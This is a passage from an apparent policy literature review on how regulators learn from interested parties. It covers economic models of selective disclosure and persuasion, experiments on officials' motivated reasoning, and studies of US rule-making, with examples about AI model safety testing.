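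Now suppose the company runs five independent tests and reports a pass if it gets one. A dangerous model fails all five only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), so 92 of the 100 dangerous models can produce a pass, as can practically all the safe ones. About 48 per cent of the models with a reported pass are therefore dangerous. The reported pass is genuine in both cases, but the regulator learns almost nothing from it in the second.

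| What the regulator sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test | 50% |
| A pass, from a company that ran one test | 31% |
| A pass, from a company that picked it from five tests | 48% |
| All five results: five passes | 2% |
| All five results: four passes and one failure | 19% |
| All five results: one pass and four failures | 99.8% |

The extra tests would have helped the regulator if it had seen them all. If it approved models that passed at least four of the five tests, it would approve about 9 per cent of dangerous models and reject about 8 per cent of safe ones, compared with 40 and 10 per cent with a single test. The five-test figures assume that the tests are independent. If the tests tend to miss the same dangers, the extra passes are weaker evidence of safety.

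Milgrom suggested a harder case, in which the listener cannot verify how many results exist, but did not work it out. Suppose half of the companies run one test, the other half run five, and any company with a pass reports it. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must put the chance of danger at about 41 per cent for every company that reports a pass. Companies that tested once would be better off if they could prove it, so they would welcome a public register in which companies had to enter each test before running it. Medicine has such a system for clinical trials, and major journals will not consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients.

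### Opponents and paid advocates

If the regulator doesn't think to ask what a company has left out, somebody else might supply it. Suppose there are five test results. The company submits the one pass, and a consumer group that has all five submits the four failures. An official who takes both submissions at face value has the complete record.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests. This is the unravelling case, in which one party is enough. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, more parties do not generally solve the problem, because two companies that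 both want a weak rule will hide the same failures. Competition can make up for the decision-maker's shortcomings if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This supports Lindblom's hope that partisans can inform each other, but only for disputes in which someone gains from revealing each fact.

The opponent also needs evidence. A critic whom the developer has not allowed to test an unreleased model may have no results to set against the one test the company passed. The cost of testing is another obstacle. Suppose a full set of tests costs $2 million and a strict rule is worth $20 to each of a million users. Together the users would gain $20 million, but none of them would pay for the tests alone. A company that expects to lose $50 million under the rule would have reason to pay for tests itself.

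A regulator that pays for the investigation itself has to choose whom to hire. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why two opposed advocates can be a better choice than one neutral investigator. The argument concerns effort. Suppose the regulator wants someone to look for reasons to tighten a rule and reasons to loosen it. If the search turns up neither, or both, the rule stays as it is. The regulator cannot observe how hard anyone looked, so it bases the pay on the decision.

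If each search succeeds half the time, a neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the rule changes has a 50 per cent chance of earning it after one search. If she carries out both, the rule changes only when exactly one succeeds, which also has a 50 per cent chance. The second search doesn't improve her chance of earning the bonus, so no bonus, however large, will induce her to do it. A bonus for leaving the rule alone would be worse, because she could earn it by doing nothing.

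Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates, one paid if it tightens the rule and the other paid if it loosens it. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance of the bonus. One who does has a 25 per cent chance, since her search must succeed and her opponent's must fail. A bonus of four times the cost of a search just covers that cost on average, so the regulator gets both searches for what they cost to carry out.

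Later models differ on how far this extends. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) allowed contracts to reward the information agents provide as well as the decision, and found that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones. But in a separate model of civil litigation, Kim found that when litigants gather the evidence themselves, the court faces more uncertainty and decides less accurately than under a centralised, nonpartisan system. The second model may be closer to rule-making, because companies and campaign groups decide for themselves how much to spend on evidence.

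### Claims that nobody can check

The results so far assume that a party can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this approach from models of what economists call cheap talk, in which a party can say anything at no cost and nobody can verify it. A company's private assurance that it tested a model thoroughly is often cheap talk.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can carry some information. In their model, a better-informed sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem stands.

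Suppose a model needs between 0 and 100 days of testing before release, with every number equally likely, and only the company knows the number. The regulator wants to require that many days, and the company wants ten fewer. The company cannot credibly state an exact figure, because if the regulator believed it, the company would subtract ten days. If the regulator then added ten days back, the company would subtract twenty, and so on.

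The company can, however, credibly say "a lot" or "a little". Suppose it says "a little" whenever the model needs fewer than 70 days, and "a lot" otherwise. The regulator then requires 35 days after "a little" and 85 after "a lot", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the model needs exactly 70 days, the company would like 60, which is 25 days from both 35 and 85, so either answer suits it equally. If the model needs fewer than 70, the company prefers to say "a little", and if it needs more, "a lot", so its answers are truthful but vague.

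How much the regulator can learn depends on how far apart the two sides are. If the company wanted only five days fewer, it could credibly use three ranges instead of two. If it wanted at least 25 days fewer, the regulator could learn nothing from it. A regulator who relies on private assurances therefore learns least from the companies that most want to avoid the rule. Every case also has an equilibrium in which the company says nothing meaningful and the regulator ignores it.

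A party may also be able to lie, but only at a high cost. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico modelled a law under which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Suppose a careful company can assemble a convincing safety file for $1 million, faking one would cost a careless company $5 million, and the fine for having no file is $3 million. The careless company pays the fine, which is $2 million more than the careful company spends. This difference discourages carelessness even though the file could be faked. Sanchirico concluded that finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence, and that evidence which cannot be falsified, even when available, is unlikely to be the best choice. But a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release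 needs to know the truth, and could learn little from a file that is cheap to fake.

### When the developer designs the test

A developer that reports every result truthfully may still have chosen the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this problem using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in 60 per cent of cases.

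The same arithmetic applies to a developer. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and the regulator approves a model when it is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. Without a test, the regulator approves none. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 safe ones. The developer can get more approved by designing a test that safe models always pass and dangerous models pass three times in seven. All 30 safe models pass, and so do 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. A model that passes is as likely to be safe as dangerous, so the regulator approves all 60.

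The regulator knows exactly how the test works and why the developer chose it, and approving each model that passes is still reasonable. But the test doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. The regulator would have wrongly rejected 30 safe models if it had rejected every model, and with the developer's test it wrongly approves 30 dangerous ones. The test changes 60 decisions in 100 without making them more accurate overall, so an observer who saw only the changes might mistake it for decision support. The test's design is a better clue to whether it supports decisions, because the test that serves this developer best never fails a safe model and passes as many dangerous ones as the regulator will tolerate.

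This requires the developer to commit to a test and report what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow thought this assumption was often a fair approximation, since the law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused and drug companies must submit trial designs to the Food and Drug Administration in advance. They also proved that the result still holds if the sender can conceal findings, provided its reports are verifiable and the receiver knows which test it ran. The receiver can then treat silence with suspicion, as in unravelling.

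The regulator can respond by raising its standard. If it approved only models that were at least 90 per cent likely to be safe, the developer would have to design a test that passed only about 3 of the 70 dangerous models, and the approval rate would fall to about 33 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow pointed out that a receiver who could commit to the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remained would force a fully informative test. The commitment is essential because a regulator that would otherwise approve at even odds will be tempted to approve a model that tests as 60 per cent likely to be safe. A legislature could remove the temptation by writing the higher standard into a statute.

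The regulator could also run its own test. Suppose it takes the 60 models that pass the developer's test and gives them the test from the earlier example, which safe models pass 90 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 40 per cent. Then 27 safe models and 12 dangerous ones pass again. If the regulator approves only these, it wrongly approves 12 models and wrongly rejects 3, so it makes 15 mistakes instead of 30.

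A developer who foresees the second test, however, will make its own test easier. Its best design fails only about one dangerous model in 28. The regulator's test then passes 27 safe models and 27 dangerous ones, and the number of mistakes returns to 30. The regulator's test is too weak to justify approval by itself, because a model that passes is only 49 per cent likely to be safe. The developer's easy test raises this to 50 per cent, which is just enough for approval. If the regulator had a much more accurate test, it could act on a pass alone, and the developer could not cancel the test's value in this way.

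A partly informative study is not always best for the party that commissions it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also modelled a lobbyist who commissions a study for a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the best policy for society and a fixed extreme position. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if the best policy for society gets more than half the weight, and with no study if it gets less than half. This holds however extreme the fixed position is.

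Industry-funded studies nevertheless often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggested that this may be because the studies' intended audience is not fully rational, because lobbyists cannot commit to leaving the results undistorted, or because lobbyists' interests differ from those in the model. Experiments can address the first possibility by examining how real officials read evidence.

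### A simulation of AI evaluation

Formal models become difficult to solve when many parties react to each other. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a market with six AI developers, a test provider, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Language models make the strategic decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in one version, and fixed rules make them in the other.

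In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues tested whether a test provider should keep its questions and its weighting of different skills secret from developers. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a developer's published score and how well its model served the customers whose needs matched that benchmark. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

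The secret versions weighted skills a little differently from the public ones. On clinical reasoning, for example, the secret version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the simulated developers were already good at. Scores rose even though the models were no more useful to customers. A regulator that required secret tests to stop developers from preparing for them might therefore reward the wrong skills.

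Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about test design. They chose the skill weights themselves, and when they measured the gap only for customers who cared most about safety, 4 of the 13 results reversed. The simulation provides less evidence on whether a regulator can learn from interested parties. The simulated regulator sees public scores, incidents and news coverage, but not the models' true abilities. The published score is always the developer's best so far, so selective reporting is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding. Dave and colleagues outlined but did not run experiments on compulsory disclosure and on audits of developers' safety commitments, which would bear directly on the question. They tested conflicts of interest among evaluators only in a small-sample comparison.

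## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

The models in the last section mostly assume a regulator that gives each result exactly the weight it deserves. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption on real officials. They ask officials what they think, randomly assign the evidence each one sees, and then record what the officials believe or do. The researchers know each official's initial view and control when the evidence arrives, whereas observers of ordinary rule-making can rarely establish either the initial view or the timing.

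### How far a result moves an official

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities to recruit 764 local officials, almost half of them mayors, at 14 of its meetings. In a half-hour tablet exercise, each official first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of one of four real trials, picked at random. Two were small (about 130 participants each, in Jamaica and Michigan) and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States).

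Officials could offer lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the trial's result. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36, and 99 per cent of them offered something. Hjort and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the evidence only to use in arguments would have no need to change their own estimate. On average, these officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the trial's result.

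Responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimates at all, and 15 per cent moved them in the wrong direction. Some of this is probably rounding, because the tablet accepted estimates only in coarse steps. Hjort and colleagues found that officials gave slightly less weight to results that confirmed an already high or low estimate, and did not respond more to good news about the programme than to bad.

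Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, did find a preference for good news. They questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results, randomly set above or below what they had expected, and assigned probabilities again.

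Participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new results and 1 means adopting them outright. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. They found no clear difference in bias between officials and the other groups, but they had too few officials to rule out a modest one. In a simulation based on their estimates, a typical participant who had seen six studies would put the programme's effect at 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would put it at 4.1. The participant would also be overconfident, with a range of plausible effects about a third too narrow.

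Officials in both studies tended to underrate the difference between strong and weak evidence. The Brazilian officials gave larger trials more weight, but not nearly enough. The Colombian trial was 11 times the size of the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. Under simplifying assumptions, an ideal Bayesian would have given it 11 times as much. Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to the ideal when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data. An official with this weakness can overrate a small favourable test even if the company that ran it states its size accurately.

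### From a changed belief to a changed policy

Mayors could report a belief on a tablet without acting on it, so Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment on what mayors did. At a convention for incoming mayors in late 2016, they randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had raised payment. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

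Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32 per cent of municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Finance staff reported much the same increase as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

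This is about as close as research comes to directly observing instrumental use, in which a finding changes a particular decision. But the conditions were favourable. The letters were cheap and politically harmless, and mayors had already told the researchers in focus groups that they wanted more tax revenue. The researchers also chose the studies, and nobody argued the other side. The case fits Sabatier's conclusion that analysis mainly affects the choice of instruments. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the evidence, from the same trusted organisation, would have worked equally well.

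Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide a sum of money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one division chosen at random. Participants who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. Weak evidence made these participants want more research even though they had no side to defend, so a request for more research is poor evidence that someone wants to delay.

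### The same numbers under different labels

In November 2014 Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The survey first asked how far they preferred public to private provision of public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later it showed some of them these invented figures and asked which school performed better:

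| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more satisfied parents, but the private school has a higher satisfaction rate, 84 per cent against 77. Other councillors saw the table with the two rows of numbers swapped, or with the schools labelled "School A" and "School B". Another group answered a similar question about road maintenance.

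When the tables used neutral names, 73 to 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no difference. When the tables used public and private labels, councillors whose views most strongly favoured the better performer were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, while those whose views most strongly opposed it were right only 38 to 61 per cent of the time. These estimates are for the two ends of the opinion scale, so the gap between more typical councillors was smaller. Three of the four comparisons with the neutral tables were statistically significant.

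Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who want a particular conclusion interpret information in ways that support it, often without noticing. Using analysis as ammunition is different, because an advocate can understand a table correctly and then quote only the figures that help their case. A councillor who misreads the table may sincerely want to choose the better school and still reach the same conclusion as a partisan.

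The Danish results have other possible explanations. Councillors who believe that public schools are generally better may have let that belief influence their answers, although the question asked them to judge only the table. Others may have used the question to express an opinion. The survey described the data as fictitious, so a wrong answer had no consequences.

Career staff also misread evidence, though their job requires impartiality. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 employees of the World Bank and of the Department for International Development (DfID), then the UK's aid ministry. Some saw a table of results from a skin cream trial. The others saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of whether a higher minimum wage raised or lowered the incomes of the poor. The skin cream table was read correctly by 65 per cent, but the minimum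 wage table by only 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the obvious shortcuts, such as comparing only the top two numbers, lead to the wrong answer.

Staff tended to misread the table in ways that fit their politics. When it showed that a minimum wage lowered poor people's incomes, staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than staff with neutral views. When it showed the opposite, staff who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly than the neutral group. Banuri and colleagues found no such pattern for the skin cream, but only a fifth of the staff saw that version, so they could have missed a small effect.

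Politics therefore accounts for only part of the 20-point gap between the two versions. The minimum wage text was also harder, since it described a decentralisation reform, limited migration and mobile capital, whereas the skin cream text described a simple experiment on patients. Banuri and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for how highly each person rated the study, but that does not remove the difference in difficulty. The political effect was also smaller than in Denmark. The staff's accuracy changed by about 13 or 14 points from one end of the opinion scale to the other, while the councillors' accuracy changed by as much as 51. The questions differed, so this is only weak evidence that professional staff are less partisan readers than politicians.

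Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, cautioned that the results did not mean that organisations are biased. Staff seldom decide alone, and colleagues or reviewers may catch a misread table. However, Banuri and colleagues remark that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes, but give no data on how often this happens.

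### More evidence, more accountability, more discussion

Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether more evidence would overcome prior attitudes by showing councillors one, three or five sets of results on public and private rehabilitation services, all pointing the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between councillors at the two ends of the opinion scale grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the amount of evidence increased. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose accuracy rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while the accuracy of those who disliked it hardly changed. Only one of the four statistical tests of this pattern was significant, so the safe conclusion is that the extra evidence did not narrow the gap.

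Making politicians justify their judgments can increase the influence of their political attitudes. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) asked 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public to judge two providers of elder care, and told some of them they would have to justify their answers. Members of the public then relied less on their political attitudes, but the councillors relied on them more. In a separate experiment, both groups put more effort into processing the information when they had to justify their answers. The councillors may have used that effort to defend their existing views. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have more reason to stay consistent because voters and rivals punish them for changing position. The 889 councillors apparently took the same late-2014 survey as those in the Baekgaard study, so the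 two papers corroborate each other less than they would with separate samples.

This result casts doubt on the idea that a duty to give reasons makes rule-making more open to evidence. But it may not apply to agency staff, who do not stand for election and whose rules a court can strike down if their reasons are bad. The audience may matter as well. Christensen and Moynihan cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent letters to US state legislators warning that misstatements could damage their reputations and cost them votes. Those legislators were then less likely to receive a poor rating from fact-checkers. Fear of being caught in a specific misstatement may make politicians more careful with facts than a general demand for reasons does.

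Discussion with colleagues may have helped a little. At a retreat for DfID economists, Banuri and colleagues gave 81 people one version of the minimum wage question in the morning and had them answer it again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent. Since nobody repeated the question alone, practice could explain the gain.

Staff's choices also depended on how a question was worded. In the main survey, they chose between a treatment with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors, out of 12,000 people infected. When the question described the certain outcome as 4,000 people saved, 22 per cent preferred the gamble. When it described the same outcome as 8,000 deaths, 65 per cent did. The economists at the retreat were also more willing to gamble when they read about deaths, and talking in pairs did not reduce the difference. In the invented case,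 the supporter quoted the failure rate and the opponent quoted the success rate from the same test. Each could expect to benefit from this effect without misleading anyone about the numbers.

### Whether controversy explains the difference

The Brazilian and Danish findings may differ because officials follow evidence on uncontroversial matters but interpret it through their attitudes on divisive ones. The experiments that changed just the labels support only the second part of this explanation. In them, councillors' attitudes affected their answers about public and private schools but not about Schools A and B.

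The comparison between countries is less informative because the studies differed in much more than the level of controversy. The Brazilian officials received a single figure that was hard to misread, while the Danes had to work out percentages from raw counts. The researchers also looked for different biases, and in Brazil they tested whether officials favoured results that agreed with an earlier numerical guess. A mayor may feel no attachment to a guess he has just made about the effect of a preschool programme, whereas a Danish councillor may have campaigned on public services for years.

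Two results do not fit the simple account. Road maintenance is less politicised than schooling in Denmark, yet when the private supplier did better, councillors' attitudes distorted their answers about roads about as much as their answers about schools. The words "public" and "private" seem to have been enough to provoke the bias. Vivalt and Coville also found a preference for good news about cash transfers and school meals, although the material mentioned no party or ideology. People who work on development programmes may simply want them to succeed.

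The Danish surveys recorded how councillors read a table but did not follow their later votes, so they cannot show that evidence fails to change policy on divisive matters. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of Baekgaard's co-authors, wrote in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expected no short-term effect but believed that evidence eventually changes political attitudes, because few politicians can keep their credibility while denying clear evidence for long. This resembles Weiss's view of slow conceptual change, and a one-off survey could not detect such change. A better test would repeat the Brazilian design on a divisive subject. Researchers could invite a random half of mayors to a session on contracting out public services and check two years later whose contracts had changed.

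### What carries over to AI safety results

None of these experiments used AI safety evaluation results. For agency staff, the safest guide is the finding that a politically charged label changes how people read identical numbers. It comes from randomised experiments and appeared among both elected councillors and career staff, in two different settings. It suggests that officials could read the same failure rate differently if the table named a Chinese developer instead of an American one, or if its heading mentioned regulation. The Brazilian result on tax letters is a weaker guide, because limiting a powerful model is not cheap and faces organised opposition.

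The size of the effect for AI is uncertain. In Denmark, views on public and private services are old and closely tied to party. Officials who have never taken a position on AI testing may have less to defend, and might respond more like the Brazilian mayors. But each table in the Danish and DfID experiments had one correct reading, whereas people can usually disagree honestly about what a safety evaluation measured. This gives a motivated reader more ways to reach the preferred answer without making an arithmetical mistake.

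These experiments also did not vary whether the supplier of the evidence had something to gain. The Brazilian mayors heard from a confederation they trusted and from researchers with no stake in tax letters, but officials who write AI rules often get their evidence from the company that the rule would bind.

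## What records of US rule-making show

The Brazilian mayors and Danish councillors responded to evidence that researchers had picked for them. In ordinary rule-making, the people who supply the evidence usually care about the result. US agencies keep unusually full records of the process, and researchers have compared drafts, analyses, comments and final texts across hundreds of rules to see what changed.

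### Whether impact analysis changes rules

When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it planned to eliminate a rule that made refiners remove lead from petrol more quickly, but it ended up adopting a much stricter one. Christopher DeMuth, the official in charge of the White House review, said that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead did far more harm than they had thought. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that the analysts put the cost at under $2 billion. They expected more than $18 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in adults, almost $2 billion from fewer children with dangerous levels of lead, about $3 billion from cheaper vehicle maintenance and $600 million from cleaner exhaust. Even without the blood pressure estimate, the expected benefits were almost three times the cost.

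In this case, officials with a declared aim received an unwelcome result before the final decision and reversed their position, which the simplest version of the ammunition account does not predict. However, the evidence that the analysis caused the reversal comes from the man who ran the review, and such cases are rare. Hahn and Tetlock looked for a general effect of economic analysis on US rules and concluded that the only evidence for one was anecdotal.

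The most favourable anecdotes come from insiders. In a 1997 study, Richard Morgenstern asked economists about twelve rules they had worked on at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They all thought that analysis had improved the rules, lowering costs in all twelve cases and increasing benefits in five. Economists have an obvious reason to favour economic analysis, but some also admitted that it had mostly settled details, such as how strict a standard should be, and had seldom changed how the agency framed the problem.

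Statistical tests give less favorable results for central review. Farrow (2000) examined 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rules that review rejected cost only slightly more for each life they were expected to save than the rules it let through. The difference should have been large if review worked as its designers intended. The final rules were also no more cost-effective than the proposed ones. A test like this cannot detect proposals that an agency dropped early because it expected them to fail review. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent could be the most important effect of review, but nobody has measured it.

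Many analyses could not have guided a decision because they left out the main result, net benefits (benefits minus costs). In a sample of 74 analyses of environmental rules, 69 per cent gave no figure for net benefits. Analyses written after 1990 were about as complete as earlier ones, averaging 30.5 on a 76-item checklist, against 30.0. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, in which a nine-member team scored the analyses of major rules proposed that year, found them somewhat better than earlier studies had, but still not good on average and very uneven. An agency that leaves out net benefits may be filing the analysis because an executive order requires it, which is close to symbolic use, or it may lack the data.

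Hahn and Tetlock counted 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had estimated most of the effects in dollars. The government issued 14 of them even though the estimated costs exceeded the benefits, by about $2.8 billion a year in total. Officials may have valued benefits that nobody could price, or the law may have left them no choice. For example, Congress itself set noise limits in the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 that forced airlines to replace aircraft early. Economists later estimated that this cost about $10 billion and was worth about $5 billion to people living near airports.

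The errors in US agencies' past estimates do not favour either the view that agencies use analysis to make decisions or the view that they use it to defend rules they already want. If they used it mainly to defend rules, their estimates of benefits should be too high and their estimates of costs too low. The White House budget office compared predictions with later results for 47 rules. Benefits were overestimated much more often than underestimated, but costs were also overestimated slightly more often than underestimated. For a 1987 rule on workplace formaldehyde, the estimate of benefits was at least ten times too high and the estimate of costs was twice the actual figure, while the cost estimate for a 1977 pesticide rule was 20 times too high. The sample was not random, and another researcher found that small changes in which rules were included could reverse the conclusion.

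Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, asked whether better-informed rules turn out better. Both had worked at OIRA and supported cost-benefit analysis. They took 109 economically significant rules from 2000 to 2009, scored how much information each analysis contained, and compared the score with the rule's net benefits. They found almost no relationship. Politics predicted the results better. They treated a rule as politically prominent if it drew more than the median number of comments or came out in the last six months of an administration. In their summary for the public, The Regulatory Review's *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012), they reported that 17 of the 25 low-profile rules had above-median net benefits, compared with about 14 of the 44 prominent ones. (These counts cover 69 of the 109 rules.)

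Shapiro and Morrall found no relationship between information and results, with one exception. Rules with net benefits between zero and $100 million had thinner analyses than rules with higher or negative net benefits. They suggest that agencies may have felt pressure to show a positive number and analyzed these rules less thoroughly to reach one. This is the most direct sign of strategic use in their data, but agencies may also have spent less effort on these rules because little was at stake.

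Like most of this literature, the study relies on the agencies' own estimates of net benefits. A more careful analysis might find costs that a hasty one would have missed, so the rule would look worse on paper even if the analysis had improved it. The finding that thorough analysis is not associated with higher net benefits is therefore weaker evidence against decision support than it first appears.

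Shapiro later studied the question through case studies and interviews with 48 government analysts. He found no instance of a politician telling an analyst what answer to produce. Politics instead determined how much room analysts had, and they found it harder to get a hearing on more prominent issues. Analysts with some independence inside their agency had more influence. In The Regulatory Review, he wrote that some officials used the limitations of an analysis to prolong a decision or to justify one they had made on other grounds. Even so, Shapiro (2015), in *The Use of Analysis in Regulatory Policy Making*, judged that every kind of analysis he studied had sometimes influenced policy and that analysis had helped governments avoid clearly unwise decisions.

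As one remedy, he and a colleague proposed doing simpler analyses earlier, when more options remain open. These would cost little compared with the possible gain. A full analysis of a major rule cost about $700,000 on average in the 1990s, while the lowest estimate of the lead rule's net benefits was $4 billion, more than 5,000 times as much.

### Whether comments change rules

Public comments let outsiders supply evidence to agencies. Early studies found little sign that commenting gave businesses an advantage. With more data, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues review this research and cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

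*When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that agencies made a change on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Comments on a rule's legal foundation received the most detailed answers but rarely led to a change of policy. That pattern fits an agency preparing for a lawsuit better than one weighing each comment on its merits, which would have no special reason to write the most about points it meant to reject.

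Alexander Love reached a similar view in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment in a final rule, about two-thirds of the time they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. The law encourages them to acknowledge comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* explains that in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* the Supreme Court described answering comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself.

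A citation in a final rule is therefore poor evidence of influence, and counting citations would overstate the effect of the best-funded commenters. Comments may still be useful, since the remaining third in Love's study did accompany a change, and a rejected comment may have made officials think.

Newer studies, such as *DOCKET* (2026), compare the wording of comments and rules directly. *DOCKET* paired comments with the draft and final versions of the provisions they addressed, and used a language model to classify 1,000 of the pairs. In 13.8 per cent, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the draft. In another 15.8 per cent, the agency met the concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent, and in the rest the comment and the provision shared only a topic. Where the agency added a provision after the draft, the final rule used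 the comment's phrasing or met its concern in 58 per cent of pairs, compared with about 23 per cent where the agency amended an existing provision.

These rates apply only to provisions that changed, so they would be lower for comments in general. Matching words also cannot show why an agency changed its mind, because it might have learned the same thing from a meeting. Fan and Yao assembled 70,075 comments on 36 rules for *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of responsiveness in EPA rule-making. Tran and colleagues cite it among computational studies that found at best weak associations between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain.

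All of this concerns rules that had a comment period. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (August 2026) reported that agencies continue to use the "good cause" exception and other mechanisms to issue rules without one, so those rules have no comments to study.

### Influence through volume

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a party can gain control of a rule-making without persuading anyone, by submitting more material than others can process. An agency must consider everything it receives, and no law requires commenters to be brief or to separate important points from unimportant ones. Lawyers who expect a court case have an incentive to submit too much. A rule may attract letters, telephone calls, meetings, formal comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions for reconsideration, all on technical points. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and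 groups with less money stop trying, which leaves nobody to point out which of the remaining claims are wrong.

Wagner calls this information capture. In the older idea of regulatory capture, officials come to sympathise with the industry they oversee, but information capture can happen even to officials who are determined to resist. It can also happen when nobody intends it, since each party may only be protecting itself in case of a lawsuit. Agencies can cause it too.

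The economic models discussed earlier mostly address the risk that a company hides its failures. In Wagner's account, the company might disclose all of them, but within 9,000 pages of material. Unravelling depends on a regulator that can understand what it receives, and rival advocates can correct each other only if both have the resources to read the file. Some of Wagner's remedies would restore those conditions. Courts could defer more readily to an agency whose rule had drawn balanced participation, the government could appoint advocates for unrepresented groups, and agencies could set dominant companies against one another.

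*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) also reports that organised interests submit massive comments that seem to be aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation, whereas individuals' mass comments tend to contain little new information. But courts may review few of the resulting rules. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they reviewed only 8 per cent of EPA's 90 rules on toxic air emissions. The threat of a suit could still have influenced the other 92 per cent without leaving a trace in court records.

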